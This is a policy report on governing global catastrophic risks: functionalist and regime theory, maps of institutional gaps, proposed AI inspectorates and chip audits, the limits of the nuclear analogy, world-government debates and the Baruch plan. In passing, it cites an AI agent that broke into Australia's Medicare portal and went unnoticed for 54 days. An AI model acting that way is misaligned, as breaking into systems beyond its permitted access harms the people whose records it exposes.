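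Cooperation would then grow task by task. States would keep their legal sovereignty, but agencies would do more and more of the practical work. Mitrany hoped that people would come to rely on these services and see less reason to fight. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life and work, the United Nations' planners took his ideas into account, particularly when they set up its specialised agencies, which include the WHO.

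His approach works best when governments can separate a technical problem from their rivalries. The superpowers could do this with smallpox eradication but not with biological weapons, although both involved the same virus. AI is hard to separate in this way because a model that can search medical statistics may also be able to break into the server that holds them, so a technical agency for AI would be dealing with a military technology from the start.

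### Keohane: selfish states need information

Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, defended international institutions on much less hopeful assumptions. In *The demand for international regimes*, Keohane (1982) argued that states want regimes, meaning shared rules and institutions for an area of world politics, partly because regimes provide information and make agreements easier to reach. In his later book *After Hegemony*, he assumed, as realists do, that states are rational and selfish, and tried to show that they would still build institutions.

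The book uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In Keohane's version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

Repeating the game can change this, and a small extension of Keohane's numbers shows how an inspectorate would help. Suppose two states play once a year, with a 90 per cent chance each year that the game continues. If one discovers that the other has cheated, both cheat from then on. A state that cheats undetected for k years gets 4 points in each of those years and 2 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for honesty. Honesty pays if

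0.9ᵏ ≥ ½,

which is true when k is 6 or less. If cheating takes seven years to discover, it pays. An inspectorate that finds cheats within a year can therefore keep both states honest even if it has no power to punish anyone, because each state will respond to what the inspectors find.

This reasoning depends on governments valuing future cooperation. A government that believes the first country to build a superintelligent AI will win for good, as President Trump suggested at the United Nations, may see one successful act of cheating as worth more than all later cooperation. Keohane's argument is much stronger for reporting incidents and sharing safety methods, where governments expect to deal with each other repeatedly and no single betrayal decides much.

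### Why a need does not create an institution

The standard objection to functional arguments is that institutions do not appear just because people need them. Someone has to propose the institution, pay for it and persuade others to join, and each government may prefer to leave that work to the others. Keohane accepts this objection and points out that Romeo and Juliet had identical interests but still failed to coordinate because a message did not arrive.

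Institutions are not always strongest where the need is greatest. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) estimates that super-volcanic eruptions occur about once every 17,000 years, compared with once in several hundred thousand years for globally catastrophic asteroid impacts. Yet no global organisation has a mandate to manage volcanic risk, and countries do not even share a standard set of alert levels. Asteroids have an international warning network and a group of space agencies that plans deflection missions.

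The difference probably lies in what people can do and who gains from it. A single space agency could deflect an asteroid, but nobody can stop a large eruption. Astronomers also share their data openly, while one international volcano database lets members withhold new data for two years. But better monitoring and food reserves would save many lives after an eruption, so the lack of an institution does not prove that one would have nothing useful to do.

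The objection therefore refutes a prediction that states will create the bodies they need, but not a recommendation that they should. It does weaken step 4, because a body that states refuse to create cannot do anything. However, states can become more willing after a shock. Governments gave nuclear inspectors wider powers only after they discovered Iraq's secret programme, and amended the health regulations only after COVID-19.

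### Mapping the gaps

Catherine Rhodes and Luke Kemp, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examined which needs existing institutions meet. They studied eight hazards: AI, asteroids, pandemics together with biological and chemical warfare, climate change, solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), nuclear war, super-volcanoes and unknown risks. They also studied inequality and ecological collapse, two drivers that make catastrophes more likely or more harmful. For each hazard and driver, they mapped the treaties, organisations and expert networks that deal with it, then described what these covered and missed.

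The results fall into three rough groups.

| Coverage | Hazards | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Many treaties and bodies | Nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and biological weapons | Enforcement, verification in some areas, plans for the worst cases |
| Mainly expert networks | Asteroids, super-volcanoes | Preparation for an actual impact or eruption |
| Little or no binding law | Solar geoengineering, catastrophic uses of AI | Almost everything |

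Two experts, Rhodes and Kemp, carried out this survey, which they call representative rather than exhaustive. They had no formula for measuring the size of a gap and could not assess how far intelligence agencies share warnings. The survey describes the world in 2019, and parts of it are out of date. Rhodes and Kemp described the development of human-level AI as ungoverned, but several governments now have AI laws or testing institutes. Nuclear governance has weakened since then, as the New START treaty is no longer in force.

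Their most useful finding for the functional argument is that few bodies prepare for the aftermath of a nuclear war, a large asteroid or a super-volcano. The bodies that deal with these hazards mostly stop at prevention or warning and leave the aftermath to general disaster agencies. The UN's Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the Sendai Framework, its main international plan, concentrate on ordinary natural disasters. Since all three hazards could darken the sky and ruin harvests, one plan for feeding people after a global harvest failure would help with each of them.

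No institution is responsible for such plans, partly because governments organise their work by hazard. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations and the International Science Council, found that this was still the usual approach. *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which contains the Rhodes and Kemp map, proposes remedies including measures that address several risks together and "tail risk treaties", whose obligations would increase quickly when early signs of a catastrophe appeared.

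### The five tasks, marked

The table below uses the evidence so far to rate the five tasks from the start of this report. "Done" would mean an organization performs the task reliably where it matters most. "Partly" means the task is performed but important cases are left out, and "undone" means nobody has both the job and the means to do it.

| Task | Nuclear war | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
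| Detect | **Partly.** Inspectors check declared plants, but not Iran's bombed sites; warning systems can still give false alarms | **Partly.** Doctors and websites spot outbreaks quickly, but governments can delay reports | **Partly.** Institutes test some models, but outsiders rarely see internal use |
| Restrain | **Partly.** Most states have renounced nuclear weapons, but no treaty limits the largest arsenals | **Partly.** A treaty bans biological weapons, but nobody enforces laboratory rules across borders | **Partly.** Washington and Beijing can block a release, but their rules do not clearly cover internal use |
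| Verify | **Partly.** Inspectors check civil material, but no longer count American and Russian warheads | **Undone.** There are no international inspectors, except for two smallpox laboratories | **Undone.** Neither power can check the other's companies |
| Respond | **Undone.** Some capitals have hotlines, but no outside body could halt an escalating war | **Partly.** Companies made vaccines fast, but poor countries waited for them | **Partly.** Agencies can isolate a server, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
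| Recover | **Undone.** No international plan would feed people after global harvests failed | **Partly.** Governments rebuild their own health systems, with limited aid for poor countries | **Partly.** Agencies can restore hacked networks, but have not faced a global failure |

Other readers could rate some of these tasks differently. For example, the testing institutes depend on companies for access, so a stricter reader might consider the detection of dangerous AI undone.

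No task in the table is rated "done", but the standard can be met. Romana Kofler, of the UN's space office, describes in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* how a telescope in Chile reported an asteroid called 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. By 29 January, three centres had independently calculated a 1.3 per cent chance that it would hit the Earth in 2032. The UN notified every member state. The estimate rose to 3.1 per cent as more observations came in, then fell to 0.004 per cent by 24 February. Detection worked without a large new agency. However, no government had a reason to hide the asteroid, as governments may have with a secret laboratory.

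### Six designs

Proposals for new bodies differ mainly in which of these tasks they would perform.

| Design | Best-known model | Main tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Detect | Cannot make anyone act |
| Standards body | Codex Alimentarius, for food safety | Restrain | Needs somebody else to enforce its rules |
| Inspectorate | IAEA | Detect, verify | Needs permission to enter |
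| Joint laboratory | CERN, for particle physics | Restrain | Achieves little if rivals keep their own projects |
| Club of allies | Export-control groups | Restrain, verify | Leaves out the main rival |
| Emergency Platform | None | Respond, recover | Starts after prevention has failed |

A scientific panel is the easiest new institution to create because governments would give up very little. It could help them agree on which AI abilities are dangerous, and experiments suggest that groups cooperate better when they know where the danger lies. But the climate panel issues a full assessment only every five years or so, and an AI panel would need to report far more often.

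Standards can be influential even when they are voluntary. The WHO and the UN's food agency jointly created the Codex Alimentarius, and World Trade Organization rules favour national food-safety laws that follow it. Countries that want to export food therefore have a reason to comply. AI standards could work the same way if large markets required them. The obstacle is deciding who should write them. The International Telecommunication Union runs regular AI summits, but as Rhodes and Kemp note, governments have resisted its attempts to gain a larger role even in managing the internet.

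Inspectorates can work outside the nuclear field. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants under a treaty that most states have joined. It has about 500 staff and had an annual budget of around 70 million euros when Rhodes and Kemp wrote.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the most developed plan for a similar body for AI. Each government would license its own companies' largest training runs, the long computations that create a model. An international agency would check whether each country's rules met a common standard, so it would not have to supervise every company. The agency would grow out of the existing network of AI institutes, starting with model tests and then trial inspections of data centres.

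Auditors could look for undeclared training runs without exposing company secrets by sending mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run would answer late, which would show that it was in use but not what it was computing. If 2 per cent of a centre's chips were doing hidden work, and every such chip failed the test, checking 150 at random would catch at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. But auditors can only test chips they know about, so they would miss a secret data centre, as nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's undeclared plants.

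Belfield would give states a reason to join the inspection agency by restricting advanced chips to countries that meet its standards. He also proposes that the United States and its allies merge their largest training runs into one project with companies, because a single shared site would be easier to secure and harder for one government to misuse. CERN is an imperfect precedent because it publishes its results, whereas a laboratory building dangerous models would have to keep secrets. Rivals might also see the joint project as an attempt to win the AI race rather than end it.

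Keohane's work explains why outsiders might distrust both the club and the joint project. Institutions can benefit their members while harming everyone else, and strong states can weaken others' bargaining positions before talks start. In Keohane's example, the United States controlled the level of Britain's financial reserves and tightened its hold on Middle Eastern oil during and just after the Second World War, which made it harder for Britain to refuse American economic plans. Restricting chips would put similar pressure on countries that cannot make them. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by a largely Chinese group of experts with a Cambridge co-leader, criticises such controls as zero-sum thinking and calls for a system centred on the United Nations.

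### The Emergency Platform

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform in 2021 and set out the details in 2023. It was meant for shocks that affect several fields, such as a pandemic that also disrupts trade and food supplies. When one occurred, the Secretary-General would bring together governments, UN agencies, development banks and companies, and press them to make and keep specific commitments. The platform would last only as long as the crisis and have no permanent staff or building.

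Guterres asked member states to give the Secretary-General standing authority to start the platform automatically. Some governments worried that it would duplicate existing agencies, bypass the Security Council or be used to interfere in their affairs. When states adopted the Pact for the Future in September 2024, they left this authority out and asked the Secretary-General only to consider how to strengthen the UN's response within his existing powers and in consultation with them.

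The platform would have cost very little and could not have ordered any government to act, so its fate is evidence that states resist new authority even when it is weak. But critics reasonably objected to duplication, since the WHO would already be coordinating the health response in a pandemic, and a second set of meetings could take up the time of the same few officials. The case for the platform was stronger for shocks without a lead agency, such as a worldwide failure of computer networks.

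### Where the nuclear analogy holds for AI

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" is popular and has its own literature. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz rightly argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides concepts, warns of past failures and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. However, the review selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations, so most of them were likely to find the history useful.

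The analogy holds best for the supply of materials. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a leading AI model needs very large numbers of advanced chips. Belfield points out that each type of equipment controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A data centre for the largest training runs of 2030 would also be hard to hide, because by his estimate it could need five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people.

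The comparison between nuclear material and computing fails on how much of each is dangerous. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, so the IAEA can use the same 8-kilogram figure for decades, but the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls as programmers find better methods. Suppose an ability takes 10²⁶ calculations to produce today, the threshold Belfield discusses, and the requirement halves every year. In five years it would take about 3 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. An agency would have to keep lowering its limit and inspecting more companies. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his plan.

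Inspecting training would also miss much of what happens afterwards. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was already running, and someone who copies a finished model does not need to train one. Running models on a large scale takes many chips, so an inspectorate could still slow the spread of dangerous uses, but a small group with a copied model might need too few chips to attract attention.

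The politics of AI also differ from those of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear plants because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers could destroy each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no comparable understanding about AI. A treaty that froze the American lead in AI would probably seem as unfair to China as the Baruch Plan did to the Soviet Union.

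People may also overestimate how strong the IAEA is. An exact copy of it for AI would exempt the countries with the most dangerous systems, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the arsenals of its five nuclear-armed members.

### New bodies or reformed ones?

Reforming an existing institution is not always much faster than building a new one. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work less than four years later. The latest changes to the health regulations took about three years. However, an existing body keeps working during the talks. A new one may also open long before it has the powers it needs, as the IAEA did.

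New bodies can duplicate the work of old ones. Some duplication is useful, because two organisations that each notice 70 per cent of dangerous events would together notice 91 per cent if their mistakes were independent. The WHO heard about COVID-19 through several channels, which helped. Duplication does more harm when it lets states choose the forum with the most convenient rules. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, while Western governments cooperate through the network of AI institutes, which China has not joined. A company could follow the weaker of two rulebooks and still truthfully claim to meet an international standard.

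An agency can also become too close to those it is supposed to control. Belfield's agency would both spread the benefits of AI and police its dangers, as the IAEA does for nuclear power. Without the benefits, poorer countries would have little reason to join. But officials whose job includes promoting a technology may hesitate to stop it. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both roles until Congress abolished it in 1974, partly because of this conflict. An AI agency would also have difficulty finding independent inspectors, since many of the people qualified to inspect the leading companies have worked for them or hope to.

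Cost is rarely the best argument against a new body. If an inspectorate costs $500 million a year and the catastrophe it guards against would cost $10 trillion, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 20,000. But nobody could measure so small a change, and almost any agency could make the same claim. The calculation also leaves out the loss of national autonomy and the chance that the agency itself does harm. Step 5 of the functional argument therefore depends on judgement about the agency's design, especially whether members can audit it and remove its leaders.

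Mineur and colleagues want to reform old institutions and build new ones in parallel. This is sensible in general, but the balance should vary with the task. Planning for a global harvest failure looks like a job for reform, because UN agencies already store and deliver food and could be told to prepare for a much larger emergency. Biological laboratories need verification, which the existing convention could provide if its members gave it inspectors. Creating a separate body would meet the same political resistance as giving the convention inspectors.

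The case for a new institution is stronger for AI, because no older organisation has both the technical skill and a mandate to check companies. It could begin as an office that receives reports of AI incidents and passes them to the right officials in the affected countries. This office would not need inspectors or a chip agreement. In the Medicare case, it might have cut most of the 38-day delay between OpenAI's discovery of the breach and the warning to Australia's prime minister, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

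## Would safety require a world government?

An office that passes on warnings cannot make a government act on them. Some theorists conclude that no agency that depends on states' consent can end the danger, and that safety requires an authority that can overrule states. Their argument is strongest for nuclear weapons, because nobody can uninvent them.

Several states have weapons that could destroy civilisation, and no higher authority can stop them from using these weapons. There is therefore some chance of nuclear war every year, and even a small yearly chance adds up to near-certainty over enough years. Treaties and hotlines may lower the yearly risk, but only an authority that can disarm every state could remove it permanently.

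This reasoning assumes that the yearly risk does not keep falling. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every twenty years, the chance of ever having a nuclear war is only about 25 per cent, because the later risks are too small to add much. A world state would also carry a yearly risk, since it could break apart or lose control of its weapons, and over a long enough period the same reasoning would count against it too. Advocates of a world state therefore have to show that it would lower the risk further than the alternatives, and that its drawbacks would be acceptable.

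### Craig: one owner for every weapon

Campbell Craig argues in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* that safety would require a world government. He defends a "Weberian" world state, named after the sociologist Max Weber, who defined the state by its monopoly of legitimate force. It would take over all existing nuclear weapons and be strong enough to stop anyone from building more. Craig argues that a weaker body would fail when it was most needed, because if a great power kept its weapons and broke the rules, that body would have to give in or risk a nuclear war.

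He also doubts that states will disarm unless they are nearly certain that their rivals have done the same. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not enough. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist, decided around 1960 that only a world state could solve the problem. But he saw no way to create one, because neither superpower would accept a body stronger than itself until they had settled their rivalry.

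### Deudney: an egg carton

Deudney agrees that anarchy and nuclear weapons are a deadly combination, but he fears a world state that could kill its own citizens with impunity. Realists often compare states to billiard balls knocking against one another. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states as fragile as eggs, so they need something to keep them apart, like an egg carton, more than they need a larger state.

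He proposes a union of states that would forbid everyone, including the union itself, to have nuclear weapons ready for use. Members would first list all the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which he says would roughly fill a high school basketball gymnasium, and stop making plutonium. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons. Each member could keep the means to rebuild some weapons at isolated, heavily defended sites, which would be alike in every country and open to the other members' monitors. More than one authority would have to agree to any use of a weapon. Leaders who broke the rules could face criminal trial, but members could withdraw from the union.

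The capacity to rebuild is meant to keep deterrence working without weapons on alert. Suppose, for illustration, that rebuilding takes every country eight weeks and monitors notice a violation after two. The violator would then be the only nuclear power for two weeks. If it could not destroy the other members' defended sites in that time, it would soon face several nuclear-armed opponents and have gained little. A false alarm would also be much less dangerous, because nobody could respond by launching a missile within minutes.

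### Who would run it?

Craig's main reply is that somebody would have to build and police this union, and that only the United States could. In a 2012 paper with the political scientist John Ikenberry, Deudney had himself called for American power to help spread liberal democracy. Russia and China would therefore see the union as disguised American dominance and stay out, much as Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. The members would have to stay armed against them, which is close to the present situation. Craig also asks whether the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials dominated the new regime.

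This objection is strong against any plan that one country would lead, but weaker against Deudney's more recent design, in which members monitor one another and there is no central army to control. Craig doubts that such a union could find hidden bombs without acquiring the powers of a state. Inspectors under the New START treaty counted warheads without such powers, but they did not have to search a whole country for undeclared ones.

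Deudney is more convincing on whether states would agree. Lewis-Jones quotes his judgement that governments are "far more likely" to accept verified reductions than to give a central body decisive military power. A government that distrusts foreign inspectors has even more reason to distrust a foreign authority that controls every nuclear weapon. Craig hopes that the great powers will compromise once they recognise their common danger. But if they recognised it clearly enough to hand over their weapons, they would probably accept the smaller step of locking them up.

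Hidden weapons are a problem for both plans. If inspectors accounted for 99 per cent of today's roughly 12,000 warheads, about 120 would still be missing. Craig's world state could use its own arsenal to threaten whoever held them, while Deudney's union would first have to rebuild one. Craig's plan therefore deals better with a determined cheat, though Deudney better explains why anyone would join.

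### Will states unite anyway?

In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Alexander Wendt (2003) argues that a world state will emerge whether or not anyone plans it. Wendt is a constructivist, a scholar who thinks that shared ideas shape how states behave. His argument starts from the desire for recognition, meaning acceptance by others as an equal with rights of one's own, for which people sometimes risk their lives. A dominant group cannot end the struggle for recognition by force, because those it dominates keep resisting and because it places little value on respect from people it regards as inferiors.

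In Wendt's account, states that recognise one another fight more limited wars, then cooperate against the few that still attack others. But a powerful state can withdraw its recognition at any time, so weaker peoples will not feel secure until a common authority guarantees their recognition. Increasingly destructive weapons also push states towards such an authority. The resulting world state could leave most politics and culture to its members, as long as it stopped them from going to war. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years.

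Wendt's argument depends on the premise that only a world state can satisfy the desire for recognition. That is doubtful, because Scots, Catalans and Kurds have sought more recognition from the states they already live in, and a world state would contain thousands of such groups. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that constructivists should leave room for people to choose differently. Campaigners may also work less hard for a world state if Wendt's forecast makes them think it is certain.

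Even if a world state is inevitable, it could come too late to prevent a catastrophic war. If the chance of such a war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in 200 years is about 87 per cent. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance over 200 years is about 18 per cent.

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler 2025), a paper from the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, uses Wendt's forecast and several others to argue that the risk of extinction will eventually fall. Whether it does affects how much effort people should put into survival now. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of extinction or irreversible collapse this century at one in six. If that risk stayed the same every century, the chance over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, and preventing one disaster would probably gain humanity only a few more centuries.

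Jebari and Adler expect a "world system of governance", which could be anything from a close union of states to a single world state. It would make war between great powers less likely and make it easier to share the cost of protection. It would also end the arms races that lead governments to neglect safety, as the Soviet Union did with anthrax. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the change would be large enough. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a world government would have only about 20 times the US government's incentive to protect humanity. Jebari and Adler reply that unification would also remove the rivalry that creates much of the danger. This reply works well for nuclear war and arms races, but less well for natural pandemics.

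But they define their system partly by its effects, including a significantly lower risk of war, so it would make people safer almost by definition. The argument depends on the premise that lasting institutions of this kind will emerge, and soon enough. They support this premise with theories that predict quite different things. Keohane, for example, explained how states can cooperate while remaining sovereign, which supports only the loosest version of their system. They also point out that trade grew from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But most of that growth came before 2008, and the great trading nations of 1914 went to war with one another despite their trade.

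### Bostrom: if anyone could destroy a city

These arguments are mainly about states, but Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers what would happen if small groups or individuals could cause as much damage. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

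Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, police cannot reliably stop small groups from acting, states cannot reliably solve their worst common problems, and people have a wide range of motives, which for a few include mass destruction.

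Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, even if they would suffer greatly for it. One in a million of today's population is about 8,000 people. If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would succeed. Civilisation could survive losing eight cities, but not eight virus releases that could each kill billions. Punishment would not deter such people, and Bostrom guesses that halving their number would cut this type of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

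That leaves catching them beforehand, which could require watching everyone. Bostrom imagines a device worn around the neck that sends sound and video to computers, which alert human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at about 140 dollars per person per year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to cover every country, because the virus could come from any that refused to monitor its citizens. A different sort of black ball, such as a weapon that gives a large advantage to whoever strikes first, would tempt governments, and policing individuals would do little to stop them. Bostrom argues that stopping governments would require an authority that could make states cooperate.

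His conclusion depends on the hypothesis, which he regards as an open question. He also lists serious drawbacks of surveillance and global authority, and doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh them. To justify building the whole system now, we would need to believe that a black ball is likely, that we would see it too late to prepare, and that narrower measures would fail. He suggests some narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone. These would help against the biological dangers we can already foresee, but not against dangers we haven't foreseen.

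People who work on global catastrophic risks don't necessarily want a world state. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 officials and other specialists in the governance of AI and biotechnology. Most doubted that existing arrangements were adequate, but several thought governance outside government was the most promising approach.

### A tyranny without an outside

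In 1795, the philosopher Immanuel Kant recommended a federation of free states as a way to lasting peace, partly because he feared that a single world state would become a despotism. Craig's earlier essay, *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), explains why a global despotism would be worse than an ordinary tyranny. No foreign army could defeat it, and rebels would have no foreign supporters. Its victims would also have nowhere to go, whereas about three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that even in a democracy, people who can move abroad have some protection against bad policies, and that voters would find a world government harder to understand than a national one.

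The economist Bryan Caplan argues that free countries also limit how long a tyranny can last. Totalitarian governments are most likely to soften when a leader dies, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China after Mao. On the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan explains that to prevent this, they would have to keep future leaders away from foreign ideas, but then they would fall behind their rivals. A world government would have no rivals. In a later Econlib post (2008), he put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years, and last at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. He admitted that this was guesswork, and because it is an overall estimate, we can't use it to work out how much a deliberate effort to unite the world would add to the danger.

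A world government could prevent war and still not be worth having, because it could also make permanent tyranny more likely. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose it would lower the chance of a civilisation-ending war by 6 percentage points and raise the chance of permanent tyranny by 4. It would then be worth having only if the tyranny were less than one and a half times as bad as the war.

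Deudney and Craig reply that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which rulers have often used to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent. This is a fair point about a government created only to prevent nuclear war. But a government that also had to catch the one person in a million who might release a virus would have a permanent reason to spy on everyone. Bostrom suggests dividing control of the surveillance system so that it could operate only with the consent of several independent bodies. That would help as long as they stayed independent, which would be hard to guarantee if one government could appoint or threaten them all.

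Another reply is to limit what the world authority can do. Deudney's survey of earlier proposals shows how much they differ.

| Design | Who holds nuclear weapons? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| World empire (James Burnham, 1947) | The United States | It begins with a war of conquest |
| Full federation (Chicago Committee to Draft a World Constitution) | A democratic world government | Its wide powers could be abused |
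| Minimal federation | A body that does nothing except keep the peace | It could use its weapons to take more power |
| Nuclear union (Deudney) | Nobody, though members can rebuild | A member could leave or cheat |

The minimal federation would have only one job, but it would hold the world's only nuclear weapons, so it could ignore the limits in its constitution. Deudney's union is safer in this respect because it gives nobody sole control of such weapons.

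### One mistake everywhere

A world authority could do great harm even with good intentions. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. Bostrom uses this case to show how a technology could carry a danger that careful experts miss. If a single authority approved such a technology for the whole world, there might be no country that had refused it. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017) uses the biblical story of a united people and their tower to question global governance as an answer to existential threats.

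The pandemic shows the value of letting countries choose different policies. If a world health authority had adopted Britain's 2011 flu strategy, New Zealand might not have been free to show that another approach worked. If ten countries choose independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that all ten make it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. A single authority with the same judgement would have a one in five chance of making it.

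But for a weakest-link good, variety is a disadvantage. If one country's mistake is enough to release a deadly virus on everyone, the chance that at least one of the ten makes such a mistake is about 89 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the single authority. This supports common rules for the few activities that could harm everybody, such as work on the most dangerous viruses, while leaving countries free to experiment with lockdowns, schools and most other matters.

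### War inside a world state

A world state would abolish war between states partly by changing what such wars are called. If China tried to leave, any war that followed would count as a civil war but could be just as deadly. The Taiping Rebellion, fought within the Chinese empire from 1850 to 1864, probably killed at least 20 million people. Deudney's own model for a union without a ruler is the early United States, which fell into civil war in 1861 after southern states tried to secede to protect slavery.

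Craig would reply that the rebels in a world state would have no nuclear weapons. That would make the war less dangerous, provided the army guarding the weapons did not split. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters cut Gorbachev's communications, including his link to the nuclear forces. The Soviet Union then broke up, leaving nuclear weapons in four new countries, and none of them was used. A nuclear-armed state can therefore collapse without disaster, but one example is weak evidence that the next collapse would be as safe. The right to withdraw from Deudney's union would give members less reason to fight over leaving. It would also let a country leave lawfully and start building nuclear weapons, which is the weakness Craig sees in anything short of a state.

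### Getting there

An attempt to unite the world could start the war it was meant to prevent. Craig writes that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against nuclear weapons, once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to create a world government. Burnham also wanted the United States to use its early nuclear monopoly to destroy the Soviet Union. The modern equivalent would be for the United States to build weapons and missile defences so superior that Russia and China had to submit. Craig considers this the most logical route to an American-led order, but warns that it carries a tremendous risk of nuclear war. A country that expected to lose its deterrent soon might decide to fight while it still had one.

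Voluntary disarmament also has a dangerous stage, when few warheads remain. Ten hidden warheads hardly matter when each side openly has 1,500, but they double a country's arsenal when the agreed limit is ten. Each government therefore becomes more afraid that others will cheat as the total falls.

A dangerous transition might still be worthwhile if the result lasted. Suppose it carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, and that success would lower the yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. After about 26 years, the total risk would be lower than under the old system. If today's yearly risk were only 0.2 per cent, that would take about 105 years. We don't know the current risk well enough to tell these cases apart, which is a good reason to prefer changes that don't require one large gamble. The European Union grew in small steps, although its members kept their armies and it could not have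 stopped Britain from joining the invasion of Iraq. Governments could also take Deudney's measures one at a time, starting with the inventory of nuclear material, which would be useful even if they never agreed on the rest.

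## Why do states and citizens resist giving up control?

In June 1946, the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control every dangerous use of atomic energy. Governments could have begun one of the plan's early steps, a worldwide inventory of uranium, that year. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and it had offered to give it up. The plan still failed, and records from both sides help to show why.

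### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, to study the control of atomic energy. The committee appointed five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. They included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. It begins by rejecting a simple ban policed by inspectors.

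Making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve nearly the same steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a government intended. One large uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such dreary work, or that inspectors could look for a factory using a method they had never heard of. They also expected Americans to resent the intrusion as much as anyone else.

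They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner intended.

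A government could still seize a plant on its own territory. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles around the world, so that no country gained a military advantage from those on its soil. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for the US Congress, they also thought a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give other countries time to attack it with conventional weapons.

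### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch thought a warning was not enough. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations and proposed that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. He argued that there would be no time for a long debate because a country might turn a seized plant into a bomb within twelve months.

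Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding penalties, which they considered unworkable. Baruch was also asking other countries to give up the veto, which the United States had wanted for itself. Wu notes that a year earlier, when governments were drafting the UN Charter, American officials had supported the veto because they would not let others send American forces into action without their consent.

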